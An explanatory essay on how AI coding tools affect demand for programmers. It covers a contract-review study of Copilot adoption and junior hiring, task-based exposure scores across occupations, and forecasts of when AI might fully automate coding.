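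Firms that adopt AI tools differ from other firms to begin with, so comparing the two can be badly misleading. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) examines 5,414 multinational firms that were already GitHub customers. After ChatGPT's release, technical hiring at the firms that would adopt GitHub Copilot fell by about 10% relative to the others, yet their technical workforce was about 7% larger, relative to the others, than before the release. The first result suggests that AI destroys jobs and the second suggests the opposite, but both arose because the adopters had hired unusually heavily in 2021, which enlarged their workforce and left their hiring with further to fall.

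Raymond and Dillon needed firms that adopted Copilot at different times for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans, and found them in GitHub's contracts. In a large company, a developer can't simply install a new tool, because lawyers, security staff and buyers must approve it first. GitHub's existing contracts already had scheduled reviews that brought these people together, so a firm could consider Copilot with much less trouble at a review than at any other time. The study works as follows:

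1. Take each firm's first review date after Copilot's launch, as it stood in December 2022. Copilot went on sale to large companies the next month, so no firm could have chosen the date with Copilot's effects in mind.
2. In each later month, compare firms that have had their review with firms still waiting for theirs. A slump in the whole industry affects both groups.
3. Measure how much more likely the reviewed firms are to have Copilot. After a year, the difference is about 20 percentage points.
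4. Measure how much less the reviewed firms hire. After twelve months, their monthly technical hiring is 7.6% lower.
5. Divide the change in hiring by the change in adoption to get the effect of Copilot itself.

This is valid only if the review has no effect on hiring except through Copilot. It could fail if companies review contracts and set hiring budgets at the same time of year. Raymond and Dillon tested for this using reviews from before Copilot existed, and found no effect on technical hiring. After Copilot launched, the firms' hiring of accountants did not fall following a review, though a general hiring freeze should have reduced it. Technical hiring fell gradually over the year, as Copilot spread, rather than all at once when the review took place.

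Firms with early reviews were larger, because GitHub's sales staff had originally pursued the biggest customers early in the year. Allowing for separate trends by firm size barely changed the results. The design is the best available for this question, though one of the two researchers works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

### From the effect of a review to the effect of Copilot

Before Copilot, the average firm in the study hired about 55 technical workers a quarter. A year after the review, the estimate for all reviewed firms is about 51. But most of those firms would have made the same decision about Copilot without a review, so the fall from 55 to 51 understates the drop in hiring at the firms whose decision the review changed.

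Imagine 1,000 firms that have had their review and 1,000 similar firms still waiting. In the quarterly figures, about 215 more firms in the reviewed group have Copilot after a year. For the other 785, the review made no difference to adoption, so it shouldn't have changed their hiring. The 215 must therefore account for the whole difference between the groups. Economists call the resulting calculation a Wald ratio:

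effect of adopting = (effect of the review on hiring) / (effect of the review on adoption) = −0.073 / 0.215 = −0.340.

The hiring figures are changes in natural logarithms. A change of −0.073 multiplies hiring by e^(−0.073), or 0.93, so 55 hires become 51. A change of −0.340 multiplies it by 0.71, so 55 hires become 39, a fall of 29%. The two results are consistent, because if 215 of 1,000 firms make 39 hires each and the other 785 make 55, the average is about 51.6, close to the 51 from the first result.

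Dividing by a number as small as 0.215 also magnifies any error in the first estimate almost fivefold. The 95% interval for the 29% fall runs from a fall of 61% to a rise of 9%, so the data don't rule out zero. The monthly effect of the review, the 7.6% fall, is only just distinguishable from zero. Raymond and Dillon therefore have better evidence that Copilot reduced hiring than they have for the size of the reduction.

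The 29% estimate is also for firms that adopted Copilot because a review made it easy. Firms keen enough to buy it anyway may have reacted differently. They might have used it to take on more projects, or they might have cut hiring further.

Copilot had no detectable effect on separations or on the total number of technical workers. The firms employed 823 technical workers on average and hired about 18 a month, so a 7.6% fall in hiring comes to about 16 fewer hires over a year, or 2% of the technical workforce. That change is too small for the study to detect, although its estimate for headcount was a fall of 1.6%.

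### Which hires disappeared

Junior software engineers bore most of the reduction in hiring. Among firms that adopted because of a review, quarterly hiring of juniors fell by about 40%, while hiring of experienced engineers did not clearly change. In 2017, Haraldsson and colleagues had expected automatic repair tools to have a similar effect.

These two estimates alone don't prove that juniors fared worse. The interval for the 40% fall among juniors runs from a 72% fall to a 1% rise, and the estimated 15% fall for experienced engineers is even less precise. A comparison of eight kinds of technical job provides more convincing evidence. Raymond and Dillon had a language model read job descriptions from before Copilot's launch and estimate how much of each job consisted of writing, testing, explaining and fixing code. The share was 47% for software engineers, 36% for application developers,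 33% for data engineers and 22% for quality assurance engineers. It was lower in infrastructure, cybersecurity and systems engineering, and lowest in design engineering, at 5%.

After a review, the estimates for junior hiring were negative in all four of the jobs with the most coding and positive in all four with the least. Hiring of experienced workers showed no such pattern, and this difference between the two groups is too large to put down to chance. Raymond and Dillon calculate that, with Copilot, the share of junior technical hires going into coding-heavy jobs fell from 72% to 52%. Young people may still be getting into technology companies, but with more of them entering through jobs in infrastructure or security.

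"Junior" has a broader meaning here than in the payroll study. It covers interns, trainees and early-career staff, and the average junior software engineer in the sample had finished a bachelor's degree 4.8 years earlier. Many would have been too old for ADP's group of 22- to 25-year-olds. The two definitions lead to similar conclusions, which is mildly reassuring, but the 40% and 19% figures don't measure the same thing.

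Companies also became choosier about experienced engineers. Among new hires to experienced software engineering jobs, the share with a graduate degree rose by 4.7 percentage points after a review, and the average hire was 1.3 years further out of college. Outside hiring for these jobs fell by about 13%, while the number filled from within didn't clearly change. So an engineer with three or four years' experience who hoped to move up by changing employers may have faced some of the same difficulty as a new graduate.

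Firms did not seem to be moving the work abroad. More than half had technical staff in India, where hiring fell by at least as much as at home, according to central estimates that were very imprecise.

### How much of the slump Copilot explains

Technical hiring at the 5,414 firms fell from 55.3 people a quarter in 2022 to 39.2 in 2024. These figures cover the decline at all firms from all causes, and are almost the same as those in the Wald calculation only by coincidence. The decline began in March 2022, ten months before companies could buy Copilot for their staff.

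Raymond and Dillon estimate how much Copilot contributed to this drop under three assumptions. If every firm experienced only the average effect of a review, Copilot accounts for 1.7 of the 16.1 lost hires, or 10%. If only the adopters that a review would sway cut their hiring, it accounts for 3, or 19%. If every adopter reacted as strongly as those firms did, it accounts for 8.1, or 51%. Under these assumptions, the wider contraction and other causes explain about half or more of the drop.

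The true value could exceed the upper figure, since enthusiastic adopters could have cut more than the firms that needed a review. But fewer developers would have found work in those years even without Copilot, because firms that never adopted it also reduced their monthly hiring rate, from 2.7% of the workforce at the start of 2022 to 1.8% at the end of 2024.

The study ends in June 2025, when Copilot mostly completed lines of code and answered questions, so it can't show what happened once agents could carry out whole tasks. It also follows large companies, 47 years old on average, and some of the people they turned down may have found work at smaller ones.

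### Do young workers always lose most?

Young workers also suffered when hiring slowed in 2001 and 2008–09, long before AI could write useful programs. A sceptic can therefore accept that young developers are in trouble but deny that AI is the reason. Brynjolfsson and colleagues discuss a version of this objection, which is stronger because it can explain the gap between occupations as well as the gap between ages.

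A hiring slowdown can reduce the number of young developers without affecting warehouse workers of the same age, even if AI plays no part. If a software company hires 25 graduates a year at age 22 and they all stay, it has 100 employees aged 22 to 25. If it then cuts hiring to 20 a year, it has 85 after three years, a fall of 15%. The number of employees in their forties doesn't change, because they joined long ago. A warehouse that hires 25 people a year at 18 and makes the same cut still has as many workers aged 22 to 25 after three years, because they all joined at least four years earlier.

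Exposed occupations do tend to require a degree, so more of their workers start at 22 or later. This could be why adjusting for education halves the gap in ADP's records. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that a similar gap appears in occupations that don't require a degree, and among 18- to 21-year-olds, although that age group's sample is small and erratic. They also argue that firms cut hiring of exposed young workers by more than the group's usual turnover would explain. These points weaken the objection but don't rule it out.

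Lee Tucker of the US Census Bureau studied early-career hiring using government records, which cover far more employers than ADP's data but classify jobs by industry rather than occupation. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, Tucker found that hiring of young people fell in exposed industries immediately after ChatGPT's release, but that, after accounting for other factors, some of these trends may have begun earlier. The records support the payroll study's basic pattern, but such an immediate drop fits a slump already under way better than it fits companies replacing beginners with AI.

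The contract study is much harder to dismiss this way. It only compares firms within the same month, so a national hiring slump can't explain why firms that had already had a review hired less. The cuts after a review were also in the junior jobs with the most coding, whereas in an ordinary downturn one would expect companies to cut junior hiring across all their technical jobs.

The sceptic is right, though, that headcounts are a poor guide to why firms are hiring less. Employment among 22- to 25-year-old graduates is a sensitive measure of hiring because nearly all of those in work are recent hires, so it falls first when firms hire less for any reason.

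### Why firms hire fewer of the people the tools help most

Junior developers gained the most from Copilot in the company experiments. Whether that makes employers want more of them depends on how much junior work there is.

Suppose a firm has 100 tasks a week and gives half to juniors, who complete 5 each, and half to seniors, who complete 10 each. It needs ten juniors and five seniors. A tool then makes juniors 30% faster and seniors 10% faster. At the same time, the firm may change how much work it takes on and who does it. The table adds these three changes one at a time.

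| | Juniors needed | Seniors needed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 10 | 5 |
| Both groups work faster | 7.7 | 4.5 |
| The firm also takes on 10% more work | 8.5 | 5 |
| Seniors also take over 10 of the juniors' tasks | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Juniors lose more because the tools raised their productivity more, so the same tasks now take fewer of them. Some of their tasks may also pass to senior engineers. This is plausible, since a senior engineer who once gave a small job to a junior may now find it quicker to ask the tool. To keep all ten juniors, the firm would need 30% more work without this transfer and 50% more with it.

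Raymond and Dillon use the same three factors to interpret their results, though they can't measure them separately. They can rule out a change in the total amount of work as the reason junior and senior hiring diverged within the same firm and type of job, because such a change would affect both groups alike.

Juniors write somewhat more code than experienced people in the same kind of job, but that seems to explain little of the divergence. When Raymond and Dillon gave junior and experienced positions separate coding scores, the difference in hiring remained almost unchanged. They suggest that how easily a company can separate the coding from the rest of the job matters more. A junior might spend the week on a login form that someone else has specified and will check, and the firm can give that whole task to a machine. An experienced engineer may write just as much code, but also decides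 how the system should fit together and is responsible when it fails.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues put more weight on the difference between codified and tacit knowledge. Codified knowledge is what people can learn from textbooks and manuals, such as the rules of a programming language or the standard way to sort a list. Tacit knowledge comes from practice, like a sense of which part of an old billing system will break if someone changes the tax rules. Language models learn from text, so they should be able to replace codified knowledge more easily. Graduates have mostly codified knowledge, while experienced engineers have both kinds.

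The researchers tested this across occupations, using formal education to help measure codified knowledge, and work experience and on-the-job training to help measure tacit knowledge. Young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, and experienced workers' employment grew faster in those that rely on tacit knowledge. After the researchers adjusted for education, only the result for experienced workers remained. This is some evidence that experience has become more valuable, but the evidence that AI is making codified knowledge less valuable is hard to separate from whatever else has happened to graduates.

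Firms may also be hiring fewer junior developers because of what they expect the tools to do. Raymond and Dillon can't distinguish the effect of these expectations from the effect of savings that firms had already made. If the expectations turn out to be wrong, some of the lost junior hiring could return.

### Where experienced engineers will come from

Nearly every experienced engineer was once a junior, so a company that stops hiring beginners is relying on others to train its future staff. This can make sense for a single firm, because training is expensive and an engineer who has just become valuable can leave for a competitor. If all firms do it, there will eventually be too few experienced engineers to hire. Raymond and Dillon mention that hiring fewer juniors could create such a shortage, but nobody has yet measured one.

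A rough calculation illustrates the delay. Suppose an industry hires 1,000 juniors a year, each becomes experienced after five years, and each then works for another 30. It eventually has 30,000 experienced engineers. If junior hiring then falls by 40% for three years and recovers, the industry hires 1,200 fewer people, and eight years after the cut began it has 4% fewer experienced engineers. If the cut is permanent, 400 fewer engineers become experienced each year from the fifth year on. After fifteen years the industry has 4,000, or 13%, fewer experienced engineers, and the shortfall eventually reaches 40%.

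The supply of experienced engineers doesn't change for the first five years, so salaries don't rise and firms get no warning. Once pay does rise, new recruits need another five years to become experienced. But a 40% cut across a whole industry is an extreme case. Raymond and Dillon's estimate applies only to firms that adopted Copilot because of a review, and some people those firms didn't hire will have learned the trade elsewhere.

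Juniors who do get hired may learn less than their predecessors did. Small, well-defined coding tasks helped beginners learn the company's software while producing work it needed. The *(Im)Paired Programming* experiment found that handing such tasks to agents can weaken that understanding. A company could give juniors practice that has no immediate use, as medical schools do, but it would be paying for work it doesn't need.

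The shortage will matter only if companies still want experienced engineers when it arrives. A graduate whom a firm turned away in 2024 would have become experienced around 2029. Raymond and Dillon think agents might extend the losses to more senior staff. If agents can design systems and take over the checking by then, there may be no shortage. Otherwise, the firms that kept training juniors will have experienced engineers while other firms are trying to hire them.

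## Is programming more exposed to AI than other work?

Economists compare occupations by giving each one a score for its exposure to AI, and the ranking depends on how they calculate the score. In ADP's payroll records, young developers are in the most exposed group, along with young accountants, receptionists and customer service representatives. If AI hurts programming earlier or more than other work, programming should be doing worse than those jobs, not just worse than less exposed ones such as cooking or roofing.

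### Scoring an occupation task by task

Many studies take their exposure scores from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), a paper mostly by researchers at OpenAI. It rates the 19,265 work tasks on a Labor Department list by whether a language model could at least halve the time each takes with no loss of quality. A task scores 1 if the model could do this by itself, 0.5 if it would need extra software built around it, and 0 if even that would not be enough. GPT-4 rated every task, while human raters mostly judged groups of similar tasks. An occupation's score is the average for its tasks, with "core" tasks counting twice as much as the rest.

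In March 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, two economists at Anthropic, published a measure called observed exposure that takes into account what people actually use AI for. A task counts only if Eloundou and colleagues considered it feasible and people use Claude for it often enough at work. It gets full weight if people hand the whole task to Claude and half weight if they work through it with Claude. An occupation's score is the average across its tasks, weighted by the time each one takes.

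The table applies both methods to an invented software job with five tasks.

| Task | Could a model halve the time? | Eloundou score | Share of time | Use of Claude | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write code from a design (core) | Yes, alone | 1 | 30% | People hand it over | 1 |
| Find faults in a running system (core) | With added software | 0.5 | 25% | People work alongside it | 0.5 |
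| Find out what customers need (core) | No | 0 | 25% | None | 0 |
| Write the manual | Yes, alone | 1 | 10% | Too little to count | 0 |
| Train users in person | No | 0 | 10% | None | 0 |

The first method gives the job a score of (2×1 + 2×0.5 + 2×0 + 1×1 + 1×0)/8 = 0.5. The second gives 0.30×1 + 0.25×0.5 = 0.425, or about 43%. Neither number is the share of the job that AI can do, because a task gets the top Eloundou score if AI halves the time it takes, which can still leave a person doing the other half.

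The ratings involve a lot of judgement. Human raters and GPT-4 agreed on which of the three scores to give only about 66% of the time, and the raters often knew little about the jobs. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge some odd results, such as a fairly high score for barbers.

Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 74.5%. The Decoder lists customer service representatives next at 70.1%, then data entry keyers at 67.1%. The programmers' lead is narrow, and programming is a very small occupation. In computing and mathematical jobs as a whole, a model could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, but Claude covers only 33%. The theoretical figure for office and administrative jobs is nearly as high, at 90%. Cooks, lifeguards and motorcycle mechanics are among the 30% of workers with no observed exposure.

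People may often use AI for tasks it does poorly. In January 2026 Anthropic also accounted for how often Claude succeeded, and found that this changed which jobs appeared exposed. Claude could do large parts of the work of data entry keyers and database architects, among others.

### Where the rankings agree and disagree

Crane and Soto compared the Eloundou scores with an earlier set of Anthropic's usage data. For each measure, they selected the most exposed occupations, which together made up about a fifth of US private-sector employment. Ten percent of workers were in the top group on both measures, 9% only on Anthropic's and 10% only on Eloundou's. Each top group therefore leaves out about half of the workers in the other. The overlap is still larger than the roughly 4% expected if the two measures were unrelated.

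Both measures put almost all coders in the top fifth of workers for exposure. The share is 99.5% in the Eloundou scores and 98.2% in Anthropic's data, compared with 17% to 18% of everyone else. The Eloundou figure is better evidence, because Crane and Soto decided to study coders partly after seeing how much people used Claude for programming. But neither figure shows where coders rank within the top fifth. Coders hold 3.7% of US jobs, so most people in that group do other work, and coders may be no more exposed than those workers.

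Usage data also depend on which chatbot researchers study. In early 2025 more than a third of Claude queries concerned computing and mathematical occupations, which employ 3.4% of the workforce. Only 4.2% of ChatGPT messages were about programming. Fortune (2025) reported that writing was the most common work use of ChatGPT, at 42% of work-related messages. An economist who had only ChatGPT data might have concluded that writers and editors were more exposed than programmers.

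Some of this difference comes from what the companies counted. The ChatGPT figures cover only consumer plans, according to The Decoder's *New data from OpenAI and Anthropic*, and they include more personal chat than Claude's. If a third of ChatGPT messages were for work, and those included all the programming, programming would still make up only about 13% of work messages. The rest of the difference probably reflects who uses each product. Claude is especially popular with programmers, so its usage data overstates programming's share of AI use in general. This was still true in 2026, when computing jobs accounted for about 30% of Claude use and 4% of US employment, according to Anthropic (2026).

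The Labor Department's task list also distorts the scores because it includes little coding among developers' tasks. Anthropic matches each Claude conversation to the task it most resembles, so a developer's request for code may well be counted under computer programmers. That would raise the score for about 100,000 programmers and lower it for 1.7 million developers, who do most of the coding. The 75% is therefore better read as a score for coding than for the people who make software.

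### Why programming might be different

The most important argument for treating programming as a special case is that a computer can check the results by running tests, and reinforcement learning depends on such checks. A badly drafted contract, by contrast, may cause no trouble until the parties have a dispute years later, and even then lawyers may disagree about whether the wording caused it.

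In August 2025 ryan_greenblatt reviewed arguments for expecting very fast AI progress that year, especially on programming tasks that are easy to verify. Such progress might have produced a 50% time horizon of eight hours by then, but GPT-5's was a little over two, so progress was slower than those arguments suggested. The 27-hour horizon METR reported in November 2026 fits them better. But METR used tasks with checkable answers, so its figure doesn't measure how far AI lags on work that is hard to check.

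Companies can also make other work easier to check. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) describes an industry that builds practice tasks for AI, such as navigating a web browser or building financial models in Excel. A practice task in bookkeeping can have a known correct balance, just as a programming task has tests. Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, took this as a bad sign for AI, since a system that learned as people do would not need special practice for each skill. On that view, other occupations would follow programming one at a time, as companies found ways to score the work. Patel has since become much more optimistic about AI's abilities, and in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030.

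Other arguments apply to programmers and to many other office workers equally:

- **Training text.** Frey and Osborne pointed out in 2013 that algorithms could learn from databases of code. Ordinary prose is even more plentiful, and translators have published vast numbers of texts in two or more languages. Eloundou and colleagues found that occupations that depend on writing tend to have high exposure, as do those that depend on programming.
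- **Digital work.** Eloundou and colleagues thought language models might eventually do "any task typically performed at a computer". That makes programmers more exposed than nurses, but not more than accountants.
- **No licence.** Massenkoff and McCrory list legal constraints and human checks among the reasons why people don't use AI for everything it could do. Their example is authorising drug refills, which Eloundou and colleagues rated as fully exposed but for which they had not seen anyone use Claude. Nobody needs a licence to write a company's website, but nobody needs one to answer its phones either. Some software, such as the programs that control aircraft, does need a regulator's approval.

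AI companies also have a particular reason to automate programming, because they employ programmers to build AI. If AI makes those programmers faster, they can produce better AI sooner, and that will speed them up again. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now bases its preferred forecasting method on this speed-up (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). An AI company would gain much less from automating its bookkeeping. AI companies' engineers also use their own coding tools every day, so they notice faults quickly and know how to fix them.

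These incentives and the ease of checking code are the best reasons to expect AI to reach programming before other office work. They explain why AI companies put so much effort into coding, but they don't show that programmers will lose more jobs than other office workers.

### Whether people will buy enough software

Programmers could be highly exposed to AI and still prosper if cheaper software led customers to buy much more of it. The economist James Bessen, who reported record developer employment in 2026, had earlier studied this effect in American manufacturing. In *Automation and Jobs* (2019), he found that employment in cotton textiles, steel and cars grew for decades while machines made workers more productive, and fell only later.

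In weaving, for example, machines eliminated 98% of the labour needed to make a yard of cloth during the nineteenth century, yet the number of weaving jobs rose. Since each yard took a fiftieth of the labour, production must have grown more than fiftyfold. Bessen argues that cloth was at first so expensive that most people owned few clothes, so each fall in price brought in many new buyers. Once people had plenty of clothes, further price cuts no longer increased sales enough to make up for the labour saved, and jobs disappeared.

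It is unclear which of these stages software has reached, but employment figures allow a rough guess. In Crane and Soto's study, employment of coders grew about 3% a year more slowly than it otherwise would have, which left it at about 0.91 of its expected level after three years. If AI caused all of this shortfall and raised output per person by 20%, the earlier formula gives 1.2^(e−1) = 0.91, so the demand elasticity e is about 0.5. If AI caused half of the shortfall, e is about 0.75. Both values are below 1, the level at which extra demand fully makes up for the labour saved.

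This estimate assumes that software prices fell at the same rate as costs, and it covers only the first few years, before companies had much time to develop new products. Projects like the Bun rewrite add to demand, but Demirer and colleagues found no rise in total use of new apps.

Interviews with employers also suggest that demand has been slow to respond. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, reports few layoffs but reduced hiring. These companies would have had less reason to hire fewer people if they had found enough extra work for their more productive staff. However, they were all Anthropic's customers, and the interviews covered many kinds of work besides software.

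The weaving precedent also holds only while people have something left to do, as the weavers did.

### What engineers would still do

The usual answer is that people will decide what to build, and Anthropic's own workplace offers some support for this. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company's AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of delays in Claude sessions came from agents waiting for a person, and that the typical employee spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. Hiring managers put more emphasis on judgement and the ability to work independently, and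 less on technical expertise.

Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, connects these findings to an idea from safety research in the 1980s, when computers began to control more dangerous equipment. Researchers found that automation gave people different work, some of it entirely new, rather than simply less work. Hochstein also points out that Wilmers and colleagues never discuss whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business.

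Even if programmers' work changes, it may still need fewer people, or different people. Junior positions have made up a smaller share of Anthropic's technical hiring as its agents do more. If most of the agents' delays come from waiting for people, the company also has a strong incentive to make agents that ask fewer questions.

Other work needs judgement too. In spring 2026 Anthropic surveyed Claude users in many occupations and asked what AI would never be able to do in their jobs. The most common answers were that AI lacked the judgement, awareness of context and situational reasoning their work required. Experienced people were especially likely to mention building trust and managing others. If the need for judgement protects programmers from automation, it should protect managers and lawyers at least as well.

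Someone also has to answer for failures. If a bank's payment system goes down, customers and regulators will hold the bank responsible, and the bank will want an engineer who can explain what happened. But one engineer can be responsible for the work of many agents, so this need may protect only a few jobs. It also protects programmers less than it protects licensed professionals. The law requires a pharmacy to have a pharmacist, whereas most companies can release software without any particular person's approval.

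### Whether other occupations are catching up

In Anthropic's survey, about 9,700 respondents estimated how much of their work AI could do now and how much it could do in a year. Close to six in ten gave a higher estimate for next year, and more than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks by then. People in highly exposed occupations, such as software engineers, expected about the same increase as people in less exposed ones, such as construction managers. The respondents were all regular Claude users and only 12% were women, so they may not be representative of their occupations.

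If AI improves equally at all kinds of work, the gap between programming and other occupations will remain. Suppose AI can do 60% of one job and 20% of another. If each share rises by 10 percentage points, the difference is still 40 points. Other occupations will catch up only if AI improves faster at their work, or once it can do nearly everything in programming and has little room left to improve there.

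The employment gap between young workers in exposed and less exposed occupations already extends beyond software. In ADP's records, it hardly changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out computer jobs. Massenkoff and McCrory found a similar pattern in a government household survey. After ChatGPT's release, people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in the most exposed occupations at a rate 14% lower than in 2022, relative to occupations with no exposure. This result was barely statistically significant, and there was no such fall among people over 25.

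The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects very different futures for the three occupations that top Anthropic's ranking:

| Occupation | Observed exposure | Projected change in jobs, 2025–35 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 75% | −7% |
| Customer service representatives | 70% | −5% |
| Data entry keyers | 67% | −26% |

The customer service figure amounts to 141,800 jobs, more than the total number of US computer programmers. TechInformed reports that the bureau expects better speech and language processing to let computers handle more customer calls. It attributes the decline in data entry to AI and older technologies, such as software that reads printed text. Computing and mathematical jobs as a whole should grow by 7%, compared with less than 4% for all occupations, partly because companies need people to build AI systems.

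Exposure scores are only weakly related to how many jobs the bureau expects an occupation to lose. Massenkoff and McCrory found that an extra 10 percentage points of observed exposure went with 0.6 points less projected growth over a decade. At that rate, an occupation with 75% exposure would be projected to grow only 4.5 points less than one with none. The Eloundou scores alone showed no such relationship. Both findings rely on the bureau's forecasts, though, which assume that AI will behave like an ordinary technology.

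Writers and translators are a better test of whether programmers were hit first. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) examines a large online marketplace for freelancers. After ChatGPT's release, freelancers in writing and similar work got 2% fewer jobs a month and earned about 5% less. Clients can stop using a freelancer at once, so these losses would appear sooner than losses among employees.

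Translation, another skilled office job, faced competition from AI before programming did, although AI companies later concentrated on programming. In *Lost in Translation* (2025), Frey and Llanos-Paredes estimated that the United States would have added about 28,000 more translator jobs between 2010 and 2023 without machine translation. For most of that period, language models could not yet write useful programs.

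### Freelance projects outside software

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects that professionals have already completed for pay, including work in architecture, video animation, data analysis and game development. An agent succeeds on a project if evaluators judge that a reasonable client would find its work at least as good as the professional's.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) reported that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. About a year later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported success rates of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

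These results resemble the earlier progress on SWE-bench, which tests AI on real bug reports. The best score there rose from about 2% in 2023 to about 64% by spring 2025, though the later score is on a cleaner set of problems. AI therefore started to improve quickly on varied freelance work about two years after it did on bug reports. The comparison is rough, because the freelance projects are much larger than most bug fixes and some of them involve software. But it supports the view that other digital work is following programming at a similar speed.

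The best agent still fails on most of the projects, and a freelancer does more than produce the files. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that required working with the client, the part of the job many programmers also expect to keep.

### When AI might do the whole job

Forecasters disagree about how long any of this work will need people. The AI Futures Project has tried to predict when AI will reach a milestone it calls the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather fire all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median estimate for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

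Reaching the milestone wouldn't necessarily leave engineers without jobs. Suppose a company's engineers could produce 100 units of software without AI, AI could produce 150 without engineers, and together they could produce 200. The company would rather lose its engineers than its AI, but it would produce 50 fewer units without them. It would keep them as long as those 50 units were worth more than their pay.

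To estimate the date, the group measures how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies and extends the trend. It assumes that the extra speed doubles at regular intervals. If AI now made engineers 1.5 times as fast and the extra 0.5 doubled every six months, they would be twice as fast after six months, three times as fast after a year and five times as fast after eighteen months. The forecast depends heavily on the doubling time and on how large a speed-up would amount to full automation.

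In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues brought their forecasts forward sharply. They expect what they call a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. With such a system, a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

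Their main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They calculate that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which puts the company five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, a scenario the group had published earlier. But METR would not be surprised if the overall speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The same method would then put AI's contribution between about 1.2 and 2.4 times, and the lower figure would be much weaker evidence for such an early date.

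The researcher Ege Erdil expects full automation to take longer. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave a median date of 2040 and about a 20% chance that AI would rapidly improve itself and surpass every human expert before 2029. In an earlier interview with Patel, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu had expected AI with general human abilities to take another three decades, so Erdil's forecast has also moved closer. The two founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so they have no obvious reason to play down what AI can do.

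Much of the disagreement is over whether success at specialised tasks such as coding will quickly lead to AI that can do all other work. The AI Futures Project expects automated coding to speed up AI research, which would produce AI that can do other jobs. Erdil has been more inclined to think that acting competently over long periods in unfamiliar situations is a separate and much harder problem.

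The answer matters to someone choosing a career. If the AI Futures Project is right, programmers may lose their jobs to AI only a year or two before other office workers, and switching to accounting would help them little. If Erdil is right, many other jobs could still need people for a decade or more after AI can do most programming.
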